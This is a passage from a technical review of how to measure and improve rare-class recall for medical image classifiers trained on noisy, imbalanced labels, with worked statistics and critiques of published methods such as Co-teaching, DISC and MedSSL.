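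As noise rises from 5% to 50%, the divisor in the formula falls from 0.94 to 0.43, so every counting error more than doubles. At 87.5% noise, the divisor reaches zero. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) points out that the true confusion table cannot be recovered when a flip table has no inverse. This also happens if two conditions have identical rows in the flip table, because the labels then hold no information about which of the two an image shows.

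A single flip table cannot describe noise that depends on the image, but a correction may still help. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) applies a related correction to calibration, the accuracy of a classifier's probabilities, using photographs that three people had labelled. The corrected calibration error was close to the value from the original reference labels, although nobody had verified the assumptions about the noise. The task was to separate animals from vehicles, so the result is weak evidence about a class with 48 cases.

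Getting trusted labels for a few selected test images is usually a better use of effort. In the example, experts could re-read the 81 images labeled dermatofibroma and the other 30 that the classifier predicted to be dermatofibroma. This would leave out only the dermatofibromas that both the label and the classifier missed, fewer than one on average if the noise is uniform. There could be more if the noise depends on the image, because the same difficult images may be both mislabeled and misclassified.

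### What 48 cases can show

Correct labels do not solve the problem of small numbers. A 20% test split of ISIC-2019 has about 48 dermatofibromas. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for recall:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed recall, n is the number of test cases and z is 1.96. A classifier that finds none of the 48 cases could have a true recall of up to about 7%. For one that finds 5, the range is about 4.5% to 22%, and for one that finds 24, it is 36% to 64%.

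DermaMNIST's test set has only about 23 dermatofibromas, so a model that finds none of them could still have a true recall of up to 14%. Testing three training runs on the same 23 images shows how much the runs vary, but the sample is still 23 cases, not 69. Several photographs of one lesion don't count as separate cases either. If the 48 images showed 24 lesions, with two photographs of each, and the model always gave both photographs the same answer, a score of zero would be compatible with a true recall of up to 14% rather than 7%.

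A developer can estimate how many cases of a class the test set needs with the approximation n = z² × R(1 − R)/w², where R is the expected recall, w is the acceptable margin of error on each side, and z is set by the confidence level (1.96 for 95%).

| Expected recall | Cases for ±15 points | Cases for ±10 points | Cases for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43 | 96 | 384 |
| 20% or 80% | 27 | 61 | 246 |
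| 10% or 90% | 15 | 35 | 138 |

A random sample with the proportions of ISIC-2019 would need about 10,200 images to include 96 dermatofibromas. At 50% recall, a margin of error of five percentage points would require 384 dermatofibromas, but the whole dataset has 239.

Comparing two classifiers on the same cases requires a different calculation, which uses only the cases where they disagree. Suppose a test set has 48 dermatofibromas, and classifier B finds 8 that A misses while A finds 3 that B misses. B's recall is about ten percentage points higher. But if the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3, in either direction, would occur about 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence that B is better.

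### Getting more rare cases

An enriched test set contains extra rare cases that the developer deliberately added. Recall stays meaningful if the added cases resemble those in the clinic, but precision and overall accuracy no longer describe the clinic. The developer can calculate precision in the clinic from recall, the false-alarm rate and the condition's real share of cases. With 70% recall, false alarms on 5% of other lesions and a condition that makes up 1% of cases, precision is about 12%. How the developer found the added cases affects whether they resemble those in the clinic. A search of biopsy records favours lesions that looked suspicious enough to biopsy, and a search with the classifier itself favours cases it already recognises.

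Pooling data from several hospitals adds cases that differ in camera, patient population and labelling rules. If one hospital supplies most of the dermatofibromas and the network has trained on that hospital's images, it may score well by recognising the hospital. Measuring recall separately for each hospital would help to expose this. The developer also has to remove duplicates, since public collections overlap.

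Repeated splits reuse the available cases. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer trains five networks, each on four-fifths of the data, and tests each on the remaining fifth. Each of the 239 dermatofibromas in ISIC-2019 is then tested once, which narrows the margin of error at 50% recall to about six percentage points. However, the result describes the average of five networks, and the hospital will use one. The interval is also only approximate, because the training sets overlap and the five results are therefore not fully independent.

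All images of one patient must stay on the same side of every split. *More slices, less truth*, an article on classifying MRI scans, notes that papers that test on randomly chosen images usually report accuracies above 95%, while those that test on patients not in the training data report 60% to 90%. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*, a study of rare neurological diseases, reports no errors on its internal test set. The researchers advise caution about this result because they removed identical files but had no patient identifiers, so neighbouring slices from one patient could have been in both the training and test data.

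### Choosing a checkpoint on noisy labels

Networks tend to memorise wrong labels late in training, so the choice of checkpoint (a copy of the network saved at one point in training) can matter more than the choice of method. Ma and colleagues report three scores for every method, which the table compares: the best test accuracy at any epoch, the average over the last five epochs, and the validation-chosen score, which uses noisy validation labels to pick the epoch. Only the validation-chosen score reflects how a developer without clean labels would choose a checkpoint.

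| Dataset and noise | Method | Best | Validation-chosen | Last five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, 50% uniform | Ordinary training | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| DRTiD, health workers' grades | Ordinary training | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| DRTiD, health workers' grades | Co-teaching | 48.2% | 36.9% | 38.3% |
| CheXpert, software labels | Ordinary training | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

Noisy validation labels were almost as useful as correct ones for choosing a checkpoint on PathMNIST, but on CheXpert, choosing with them gave worse results than training to the end. Some entries in LNMBench must be wrong, because they list a validation-chosen score higher than the best score, which is impossible. For DivideMix on BloodMNIST with 50% noise, for example, the validation-chosen score is listed as 90.5% and the best score as 85.0%.

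In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) make a theoretical case for choosing a classifier by its accuracy on noisy labels. They proved that the classifier with the highest accuracy on noisy labels also has the highest true accuracy, assuming that errors depend only on the true class, that the correct label is the most common one in every class and that a perfect classifier exists. They also calculate that, with 99% probability, accuracy measured on 1,000 noisy validation images is at most 4.8 points higher than accuracy across the whole noisy distribution. They conclude that a small noisy validation set is reliable.

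That margin is too wide to protect rare classes. Dermatofibromas, vascular lesions and squamous cell carcinomas together make up 4.4% of ISIC-2019, so a checkpoint could stop recognizing all three and still be within the margin. Dermatofibroma alone makes up 0.9%, and a margin smaller than that would require about 26,000 validation images, more than the dataset contains. The bound is a worst case, and comparing two checkpoints on the same images is more precise, but a rare class still gives only a weak signal.

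A validation set of 2,533 images, a tenth of ISIC-2019, might contain 24 dermatofibromas. If its labels have 50% uniform noise, a checkpoint that classifies every dermatofibroma correctly scores only about ten more correct answers than one that classifies them all as naevi. Raising naevus recall by two points adds about eleven. If naevus recall keeps improving while dermatofibroma recall falls, choosing by overall accuracy will pick the later checkpoint.

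Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. On DRTiD, Co-teaching failed completely on the two most severe grades of diabetic eye disease, but Ma and colleagues do not state which checkpoint their per-class results come from. Publishing per-class recall at all three checkpoints would show whether the failure depends on the checkpoint.

A developer can reduce the risk by getting trusted labels for the rare classes in the validation set and choosing the checkpoint with the highest balanced accuracy. With 24 dermatofibromas, classifying one more correctly still raises balanced accuracy by half a point. The best score among 100 checkpoints will therefore be partly due to luck, and that checkpoint's real recall can only be measured on a separate test set.

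### Subgroups hidden inside a class

Even a correctly measured recall for a class averages over cases that may differ greatly. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested a network trained on ChestX-ray14 to detect pneumothorax. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients already treated with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. The network did worse on the untreated fifth of the cases, which are the most dangerous, and the overall score did not show this.

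A second network, trained to detect hip fractures, had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but 91.1% for one uncommon type of fracture and 90.0% for subtle fractures. The paper lists 38 subtle fractures. Finding 34 of them would give a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 96%, so it is uncertain how much lower the sensitivity is for subtle fractures.

The most common subgroup can be the hardest to classify. In MURA, a network found the 11% of abnormal studies that contained metal hardware more easily than average, with an AUROC of 0.98. It did worst on degenerative joint disease, the most common subgroup at 43%, with an AUROC of 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and radiologists had often recorded it as normal.

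Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can label subtypes in the test set in advance, which works only for subtypes they think of. They can look through the classifier's mistakes for patterns, which is how they noticed the missing drains. A program can also group the images by the features the network computes, so that experts can inspect groups with many errors. In the pneumothorax data, drains appeared in 17% of images in the group with many errors and 84% in the group with few. On MURA, this grouping did not separate the subgroups.

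*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason grouping can fail. Training tends to make a network insensitive to irrelevant differences, such as how the scanner produced the image, so its features may not separate the images those differences affect. Hospital records are an alternative, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the recorded details don't always match the subgroups on which a classifier fails.

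Rare classes are the hardest to check. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered only groups with more than 100 images, and a test split with 48 dermatofibromas is too small to contain a dermatofibroma group of that size. If a quarter of the 48 belonged to an unusual subtype and the classifier missed all 12, its true recall for that subtype could still be as high as 24%. With so few cases, though, an expert can look at every missed dermatofibroma and note what the images have in common.

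## Testing whether wrong labels are the cause

A recall of 5% on dermatofibroma, even when measured with correct test labels and enough cases, does not show a developer what to fix. The class may have too few training images, the condition may be hard to recognise in a photograph, wrong labels may have impaired training, or a filter may have discarded images needed for training. Several of these causes can be present at once, and they require different remedies.

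Scarcity alone can do severe damage. *MONICA* subsampled ISIC-2019 to three imbalance ratios, added no wrong labels and trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

| Imbalance ratio | Training images in the three smallest classes | Recall, two largest classes | Recall, three smallest classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 330 | 79% | 38% |
| 200 | about 190 | 79% | 27% |
| 500 | about 90 | 78% | 13% |

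The image counts assume 5,000 images in the largest class, which reproduces the published totals. Someone who saw results like those in the last row in a dataset with known labelling errors would be inclined to blame the errors.

### Eight training conditions

A developer can separate the causes by training the same network under all eight combinations of three choices: balanced or imbalanced data, correct or noisy labels, and plain or noise-resistant training. Each trained network is then evaluated on the same test set. The results below are invented examples of recall for the rarest class, with a filter as the noise-resistant method.

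| Training data | Labels | Plain training | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Correct | 85% | 84% |
| Balanced | Noisy | 78% | 82% |
| Imbalanced | Correct | 60% | 50% |
| Imbalanced | Noisy | 30% | 5% |

The first cell measures how hard the diagnosis is. Even with plenty of correctly labelled images, the network misses 15% of the cases. With plain training on correct labels, making the class rare lowers the share of cases the network detects by 25 points, from 85% to 60%.

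Wrong labels cost 7 points in the balanced data and 30 points in the imbalanced data. The difference between these two costs is the interaction:

interaction = (60 − 30) − (85 − 78) = 23 points

Most of the harm from wrong labels here occurs because the class is rare. An interaction near zero would mean that wrong labels hurt the class about equally whether it is rare or common.

The filter gains 4 points on balanced noisy data and loses 25 on imbalanced noisy data. It also loses 10 points on imbalanced data with correct labels, so it discards useful rare images.

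If the developer's classifier is the one with 5% recall, switching off the filter would raise recall to 30%, and correcting the labels as well would raise it to 60%. The share of the 80-point gap attributed to wrong labels depends on the order in which the three factors are added. Starting from the first cell, adding scarcity, then noise, then the filter lowers recall by 25, 30 and 25 points, while adding the filter, then noise, then scarcity lowers it by 1, 2 and 77.

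A recall close to zero can also hide an interaction between wrong labels and class imbalance. At *MONICA*'s imbalance ratio of 500, wrong labels could lower recall on the smallest classes by at most 13 more points, however harmful they were. At a milder ratio, recall starts higher, so a larger drop can be measured.

A hospital with 115 dermatofibromas cannot build a large balanced dataset, but the two imbalanced rows are enough to decide whether to correct labels or drop a filter. Filling in those rows requires trusted labels for the training images, which are the main expense.

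### Thinning the classes

Researchers usually start from a nearly balanced dataset and remove images according to an exponential rule:

N_j = N_0 × r^(−j/(K − 1))

N_0 is the size of the largest class, r is the imbalance ratio, K is the number of classes, and j runs from 0 for the largest class to K − 1 for the smallest. With nine classes and a ratio of 100, each class has 56% as many images as the one before (100^(−1/8) ≈ 0.56). The table shows the effect 20% uniform noise would have if the largest class had 10,000 images.

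| j | Images left | Correct labels after noise | Wrong labels after noise | Label purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 318 | 96% |
| 1 | 5,623 | 4,498 | 427 | 91% |
| 2 | 3,162 | 2,530 | 489 | 84% |
| 3 | 1,778 | 1,422 | 524 | 73% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 800 | 543 | 60% |
| 5 | 562 | 450 | 554 | 45% |
| 6 | 316 | 253 | 560 | 31% |
| 7 | 178 | 142 | 564 | 20% |
| 8 | 100 | 80 | 565 | 12% |

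Thinning leaves 22,719 of the original 90,000 images. Comparing this set with the full one would mix the effects of imbalance and dataset size, so the balanced set should also have 22,719 images, or about 2,524 per class. Another balanced set with only 100 images per class would show whether the classifier does poorly on the rarest class because that class has few images or because the other classes have many more.

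The order in which the researcher adds noise and thins the classes affects how many wrong labels the smallest class has. If the researcher adds noise first and then thins by recorded label, the smallest class has 100 recorded images, of which about 80 are labelled correctly. If the researcher thins first, as in the table, the class still has about 80 correctly labelled images, but it also has 565 wrongly labelled ones. Both datasets would have the same description, "ratio 100 with 20% noise".

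It also matters which diagnosis is rare. If the last class in the list is always the smallest, its rarity is confounded with how hard it is to classify. Repeating the experiment with the classes in a different order separates the two.

### Choosing the errors to add

Uniform noise is the easiest to compare with other research, but it also changes the imbalance. *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (Akhtar, J. et al., 2026) thinned CIFAR-10 to an imbalance ratio of 101. Replacing 20% of the labels at random lowered the ratio, counted by recorded label, to 13, and replacing 40% lowered it to 5.7. Uniform noise also creates part of the interaction between noise and imbalance by construction. In the example above, a 20% error rate gives the ninth class a purity of 80% in the balanced data and 12% in the imbalanced data.

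A flip table made by re-reading the hospital's own images is a better guide to the effects of its label errors. The developer can add errors at the measured rates, then at half and double those rates, to see whether recall changes. To test whether it matters which class the errors fall on, the developer can move errors between classes while keeping their total number fixed. *Identifying Learners Robust to Low Quality Data* (Folleco, Khoshgoftaar and colleagues, 2009) used a similar approach with records of software faults, varying the overall noise level and the share of minority cases with errors separately, then testing the interaction between the two.

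Because the researcher knows which labels are wrong, they can easily add a condition that trains only on the correctly labeled images, as a perfect filter would. In the example, the rarest class would keep its 80 correctly labeled images and lose the 565 mislabeled ones. If recall is 57% with the perfect filter and 5% with the real one, the problem is how the real filter selects images.

In the conditions with correct labels, Co-teaching should discard the same share of examples as in the noisy conditions. If the researcher sets its noise rate to zero, it discards nothing, and the comparison doesn't test the filter.

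### Validation labels and the number of runs

Test labels must stay correct in all eight conditions, or errors in them will look like damage from training. Correct validation labels are also preferable here, although a hospital may not have them. Without them, wrong labels affect the noisy conditions twice, in training and in the choice of checkpoint. Akhtar and colleagues set aside a balanced validation set before thinning. Khanal and colleagues, in their experiment on organs and tissues, kept the validation labels correct and chose the checkpoint by average per-class recall. The rule for choosing the checkpoint should be the same in every condition.

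Each run should redraw the thinned images and the wrong labels as well as the network's starting weights. Suppose recall on the rare class varies between runs with a standard deviation of five points. The interaction combines four averages, so its standard error is 2 × 5/√n for n runs per condition. The 95% margin is about 13 points either way with three runs per condition, about 6 with ten, and under 4 with thirty.

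Three runs, the usual number in this field, could therefore detect the 23-point interaction in the illustrative table but would probably miss a 10-point one. More runs are feasible with small networks and datasets. Espis, Marzi and Diciotti (2025), in *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning*, ran 30 repetitions per setting to compare balanced and imbalanced medical training sets, though without label noise.

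### Three experiments that each cover half the design

No published experiment on medical images appears to cover all eight conditions. Three come close, each covering a different four.

| Experiment | Balanced and imbalanced data? | Correct and noisy labels? | Plain and noise-resistant training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | both | both | plain only |
| Akhtar and colleagues | imbalanced only | both | both |
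| Ma and colleagues | both | noisy only | both |

*An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (Gu, Masotto and colleagues, 2021) compares training on correct and noisy labels. The experiments were run on photographs of cats and dogs and on PatchCamelyon, a set of lymph-node tissue images with and without tumour. They varied the share of the majority class while keeping the total number of images fixed. The gap in performance between training on correct and noisy labels grew as the classes became more imbalanced.

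This is the most direct evidence for an interaction, but part of it may come from how Gu and colleagues scored the networks. They gave the test set the same imbalance as the training set and used measures based on precision. Suppose noise raises a classifier's false-alarm rate from 2% to 5% and leaves recall at 80%. Precision falls from 98% to 94% if half of the test images show the condition, but from 68% to 46% if only 5% do. The measured damage would grow with imbalance even though the change in error rates was the same. Per-class recall would not have this problem.

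Akhtar and colleagues tested loss functions on imbalanced sets of everyday photographs. On CIFAR-10, balanced accuracy with plain training fell from about 67% with correct labels to 49% with 20% uniform noise and 39% with 40%. Recall on the smallest third of the classes was 25% at 20% noise and 4% at 40%. Their own method, which corrects for class size and limits the influence of labels that fit poorly, raised that recall to 50% and 35%, respectively.

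On a harder set with 200 classes and 40% noise, the same method had higher balanced accuracy than plain training (15.2% against 13.4%) but lower recall on the smallest third of classes (0.06% against 0.45%). Both recalls are close to zero, so the difference between them means little, but balanced accuracy improved without any recovery in the rarest classes. The experiment had no balanced condition, so it cannot show whether the noise would have harmed classes of equal size less.

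### PathMNIST with and without imbalance

Ma and colleagues come closest to the full design with medical images and filters. They thinned PathMNIST with the exponential rule at a ratio of 100 and compared the thinned set with the original data. The table gives overall accuracy at 20% image-dependent noise, averaged over the last five epochs.

| Method | Original PathMNIST | Long-tailed PathMNIST | Recall on long-tailed data, compared with plain training |
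|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 86.0% | 82.5% | – |
| CDR | 89.3% | 87.1% | higher in every class |
| Co-teaching | 90.5% | 87.6% | lower in minority classes |
| DISC | 88.0% | 88.2% | lower in minority classes |

On the original data, Co-teaching, DISC and CDR all beat cross-entropy in every class. Co-teaching and DISC had therefore classified the tissues they neglected in the long-tailed version well when images were plentiful, so it is unlikely that they neglected them because those tissues are intrinsically hard to diagnose. CDR, which discards no images, did not neglect them, which suggests that the cause is image selection rather than noise-resistant training in general.

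Overall accuracy would have led to the opposite conclusion. Co-teaching's lead over cross-entropy grew from 4.5 points on the original data to 5.1 on the long-tailed data, and DISC's lead grew from 2.0 to 5.7. At 50% noise, however, the leads shrank from 30 to 16 points for Co-teaching and from 26 to 17 for DISC.

CDR's advantage over cross-entropy depends on when training stops. At the checkpoint chosen on noisy validation labels, CDR's overall accuracy on the long-tailed data was 87.8%, slightly below cross-entropy's 88.2%. Co-teaching and DISC were still more accurate than cross-entropy at that checkpoint, with 90.2% and 91.5%. Ma and colleagues chart the per-class results without listing the values, so the size of the loss in the minority classes is hard to judge.

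The experiment omits all four conditions with correct labels, so it cannot show how much recall cross-entropy lost to wrong labels and how much to thinning, or whether the filters would have discarded rare tissues even without wrong labels. *MONICA* includes a long-tailed PathMNIST with no added noise, but it uses different training settings and a different selection of images, so its scores cannot replace the missing results. The long-tailed version is also much smaller than the original, so imbalance may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

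### Results with real labelling errors

Ma and colleagues also trained on three datasets whose label errors came from people or software. The scores are again overall accuracies over the last five epochs, along with how many of the ten noise-resistant methods did worse than cross-entropy.

| Method | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 46.4% | 65.6% | 37.1% |
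| SCE | 56.0% | 65.9% | 40.5% |
| CDR | 50.8% | 67.9% | 38.0% |
| Co-teaching | 38.3% | 62.4% | 35.3% |
| DISC | 45.2% | 54.0% | 31.4% |
| DivideMix | 41.1% | 54.0% | 21.2% |
| Methods below cross-entropy, last five epochs | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Methods below cross-entropy, checkpoint chosen on noisy validation labels | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

According to the paper's text, only SCE beats cross-entropy on DRTiD at the end of training. In the paper's table, CDR, VolMinNet and Co-teaching+ also beat cross-entropy, Co-teaching+ by only 0.4 points.

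On both eye datasets, DISC had the highest recall for photographs with no retinopathy and scored near zero on every other grade. Co-teaching failed on the severe grades in DRTiD and on every grade except "no retinopathy" in Kaggle DR+. On CheXpert, the methods in the per-class comparison beat cross-entropy only on the largest class. These failures led Ma and colleagues to propose MedSSL, a modification of DISC and DivideMix.

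The pattern resembles what the filters did on DermaMNIST, where they discarded correctly labelled images of the rarest diagnoses. However, the real datasets cover only the two conditions with imbalanced data and noisy labels. DRTiD has 1,600 training photographs, so scarcity could explain much of the poor recall on severe grades. Ma and colleagues say they did not analyse the failures on Kaggle DR+ further because the dataset lacks true labels.

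Results on artificial data can look more favourable. In the *CARE* experiments, Li and colleagues found that standard methods for noisy labels beat cross-entropy on imbalanced data with wrong labels. This may be because artificial errors are easier to handle, but the images, networks and class sizes also differ.

### What artificial errors leave out

In the simulated noise that Ma and colleagues call image-dependent, the image affects which wrong label it might get, but not how likely it is to get one. A blurred photograph of an ambiguous lesion is no more likely to be mislabeled than a clear photograph of a typical one. They draw each image's error rate at random, but because each image receives only one label, this is in practice the same as giving every image about a 20% chance of a wrong label at the 20% setting.

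The wrong labels also come from a network trained on the test set. *MONICA* notes that PathMNIST's test images come from a different clinical centre than its training images. Some of the simulated confusions may therefore reflect differences in how the two centres prepare tissue. These differences would not mislead a pathologist who works with the training centre's slides every day.

Gu and colleagues instead simulated errors by training several networks on correctly labelled images and using the networks' predictions as labels for the rest. Images that are hard for a network therefore get more errors. They compared these labels with those many people had given to everyday photographs, after increasing the share of human mistakes to match. On a scale where 0 means identical label distributions, their low-noise version scored 0.180, compared with 0.196 for errors drawn from a flip table and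 0.207 for uniform errors. The simulation was thus slightly closer to human labelling than either alternative.

On two-class datasets, including the tissue images, most training methods did worse with simulated rater errors than with the same number of uniform errors. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, most did better with rater errors, probably because the raters confused similar classes and left the boundaries between dissimilar ones intact. But on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the advantage of noise-resistant methods over plain training was usually smaller when the labels had rater errors than when they had uniform ones. A filter's success on uniform noise is therefore weak evidence that it will help in a hospital.

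Even rater networks cannot reproduce some real label errors, such as the emphysema mix-up in ChestX-ray14 or a finding that a radiologist inferred from the patient's history.

Researchers can avoid simulating label errors by using datasets with two sets of labels. With DRTiD, they could train the same network separately on the health workers' grades and the expert grades, then compare recall for every grade. The chest X-rays that Bernhardt and colleagues used would also work, although some of the wrong labels are artificial. To test the effect of greater imbalance without adding label errors, researchers could remove images from either dataset, using the more accurate labels to choose which ones.

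## Choosing a remedy and checking that it helps the rare classes

Researchers have proposed remedies for filters that discard images of rare classes and for wrong labels within those classes. Most report only overall scores, so it is often unclear whether the remedies help the rare classes.

### Training without a filter

If recall on the rare class rises when the developer switches the filter off, leaving it off is the simplest repair. A robust loss can then limit some of the harm from wrong labels without discarding any images.

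The results by class are mixed. Ma and colleagues found that CDR, which restricts updates to some of the network's weights, beat ordinary training in every class of DermaMNIST at 20% image-dependent noise. At 50% noise, however, its recall fell in every class. On DRTiD, with the health workers' grades, the robust loss SCE had higher recall than ordinary training in every grade except "class 5", presumably the most severe of the five. On Kaggle DR+, SCE beat ordinary training only on photographs with no retinopathy. A robust loss is worth testing, but it does not reliably help the rarest class.

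### Selecting within each class

Small-loss selection makes all the classes compete for the same places. Liu and colleagues give each recorded class its own quota instead:

quota = (1 − noise rate) × training images / number of classes

Within each class, the method keeps the images with the lowest losses until the quota is full. If a class has fewer images than the quota, it keeps them all.

A quota guarantees that images labeled dermatofibroma stay in training, but most of those labels may be wrong. The ISIC-2019 training split with 50% uniform noise has a quota of 1,108 images per class. The table shows the method's best possible result, in which the network ranks every correct label in a class ahead of every wrong one.

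| Recorded label | Images with this label | Correct labels | Kept | Highest possible purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naevus | 5,129 | 4,507 | 1,108 | 100% |
| Melanoma | 2,623 | 1,583 | 1,108 | 100% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 2,263 | 1,163 | 1,108 | 100% |
| Benign keratosis | 2,054 | 918 | 1,108 | 83% |
| Actinic keratosis | 1,527 | 303 | 1,108 | 27% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 1,455 | 220 | 1,108 | 20% |
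| Vascular lesion | 1,342 | 89 | 1,108 | 8% |
| Dermatofibroma | 1,339 | 84 | 1,108 | 8% |

Even with perfect rankings, only 56% of the selected labels would be correct. The method would also reject about 3,400 correctly labelled naevi. At 20% noise, the quota rises to 1,773, so the method keeps all 636 recorded dermatofibromas, including the mislabelled ones.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some mislabelled images in small classes will be selected. To limit the harm, they blend each selected image and its label with another selected image and its label. The image with the higher confidence, meaning the network's highest probability for any diagnosis, gets more weight, and so does its label. If the network gives a high probability of naevus to a naevus mislabelled as a dermatofibroma, the image and its wrong label can therefore get the larger weight.

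On CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday photographs, the full method reached a balanced accuracy of 75.4% with an imbalance ratio of 50 and 20% uniform noise, compared with 52.2% for ordinary training and 55.5% for Co-teaching. At 60% noise, the figures were 54.1%, 24.0% and 21.3%. The main results do not include recall for the small classes. The method also relabels rejected images, so the quotas may account for only part of the gain.

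Quotas suit a rare class with high label purity, as when a hospital's doctors miss some dermatofibromas but rarely label anything else as dermatofibroma. When purity is 6%, a developer could set the quota to the estimated number of correct labels, here 84, but that works only if the network can already rank the real dermatofibromas first. Having experts re-read all 1,339 images would be more reliable.

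### Selecting by how steady the gradients are

Khanal and colleagues fill some of the places with images whose gradients change little between epochs. A gradient here measures how strongly each of the network's features affects the score for the image's recorded label. The variance of gradients of an image is:

VOG = (1/D) Σ √[(1/t) Σ (g − mean g)²]

The inner sum runs over the last t epochs and the outer sum over the D features (512 in a ResNet18). Because of the square root, this is really an average standard deviation. If the gradient for one feature is 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 in five successive epochs, that feature contributes 0.06. Values of 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4 have the same mean but contribute 0.30. The method favors images with low values, even if their losses are high.

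The effect depends on which score the method takes the gradient of. In a ResNet18, the 512 features feed a single linear layer. If the score is that layer's raw output, the gradient is the layer's weights for the recorded diagnosis, which at any point in training are the same for every image with that label. The method would then rank classes rather than images. If the score is the softmax probability, the gradient differs between images, but it stays close to zero as long as the probability does. A naevus mislabelled as a dermatofibroma could then have as steady a gradient as a real dermatofibroma that the network has not learned. A developer should check which score the published code uses before using the method.

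The mix ratio is the share of places that go to these images.

| Dataset | Noise rate | Best mix ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC-2019 | 40% | 0 |
| ISIC-2019 | 50% | 0.2 |
| Long-tailed colon tissue | 70% and 80% | 1 |

The best ratio varies across the whole range, from ordinary Co-teaching to ignoring the loss entirely. A ratio that worked elsewhere is therefore a poor guide, and a hospital would need trusted validation labels to choose one. Khanal and colleagues report results for three rare diagnoses, but a single failed run of Co-teaching may account for the improvement on two of them.

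### A different threshold for each class

MedSSL, the modification that Ma and colleagues propose for DISC and DivideMix, makes three changes. During warm-up it uses label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty. It adds a noise-tolerant loss on the selected images. It also replaces the common selection threshold with one for each class, because networks are usually less confident about rare classes:

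α = (ln n − ln n_min) / (ln n_max − ln n_min)

threshold = λ_head − (λ_head − λ_tail) × α

Here n is the number of images in the class, λ_head is the bound for common classes and λ_tail is the bound for rare ones. The published version adds a tiny constant to the first denominator to avoid division by zero.

As printed, the formula reverses the thresholds. The smallest class has an α of 0 and gets λ_head, the bound meant for common classes, while the largest has an α of almost 1 and gets a threshold close to λ_tail, the bound meant for rare ones. The table uses class sizes from HAM10000 and invented bounds of 0.7 for λ_head and 0.3 for λ_tail.

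| Diagnosis | α | Threshold as printed | Threshold with the bounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naevus | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Melanoma | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Vascular lesion | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Dermatofibroma | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The printed formula requires more confidence for a dermatofibroma label than for a naevus label, the opposite of what Ma and colleagues describe. The error may be only in the paper, so anyone who uses MedSSL should check the code to see which class requires more confidence.

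| Method | DRTiD, last five epochs | Kaggle DR+, last five epochs | CheXpert, last five epochs | DRTiD, checkpoint chosen on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.4% | 65.6% | 37.1% | 59.4% |
| DISC | 45.2% | 54.0% | 31.4% | 44.3% |
| DISC with MedSSL | 57.2% | 68.5% | 40.7% | 58.2% |
| DivideMix | 41.1% | 54.0% | 21.2% | 52.7% |
| DivideMix with MedSSL | 50.7% | 63.1% | 35.0% | 57.0% |

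MedSSL raised DISC's accuracy on DRTiD by 12 points at the end of training. But ordinary training was still slightly better at the checkpoint that a developer without clean labels would choose.

These are overall accuracies, and Ma and colleagues do not report MedSSL's recall by grade. On DRTiD, unmodified DISC correctly classified almost no photographs except those with no retinopathy. If it already classified nearly all of those correctly, most of the 12 points must come from other grades, but that could mean only the more common ones. Because the three changes were made together, the contribution of the class thresholds is also unknown.

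### Medical methods built for both problems

Some methods for medical images give suspect images less weight in training instead of removing them. Ju and colleagues run each image through the network several times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and average the probabilities. The more the average is spread over several diagnoses, the higher the image's uncertainty and the lower its weight. An image with a normalised uncertainty of 0.8, for example, gets a weight of 0.2.

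This uncertainty does not depend on the recorded label, so an image keeps its full weight whenever the network is confident, even if its prediction contradicts the label. This protects the rare class when the network mistakes a real dermatofibroma for a naevus, but it also keeps naevi that were mislabelled as dermatofibromas. The method also drops images on which doctors disagreed strongly, and Ju and colleagues acknowledge that it removes some difficult images from minority classes.

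*BAW* (Pan, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) also uses weights, with a loss that adapts to each batch. In *Learning Robust Classifier for Imbalanced Medical Image Dataset with Noisy Labels*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2023) still remove wrong labels but make the two-curve test class-aware. They point out that a class can have high losses because it is hard to recognise as well as because it is small. They report better classification on two imbalanced clinical datasets. QMix (2025) tries to separate mislabelled retinal photographs from those of poor quality, which can also have high losses.

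LNMBench did not test methods designed for medical label noise, because Ma and colleagues could not find public implementations. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether these methods protect rare classes better than Co-teaching or DISC.

More detailed results are available for chest X-rays. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *NVUM*, keep a running record of the network's scores for every training image. For each finding, the record changes as follows:

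new record = 0.9 × old record + 0.1 × (current score − ln share of the finding)

An extra term in the loss rewards the network for agreeing with the record of its early scores, so a wrong label that conflicts with those scores has less influence. Subtracting the natural logarithm of the share of images in which a finding is recorded from that finding's score favours rare findings. This adds 5.3 to the score of a finding recorded in 0.5% of images, and 1.6 to the score of one recorded in 20%.

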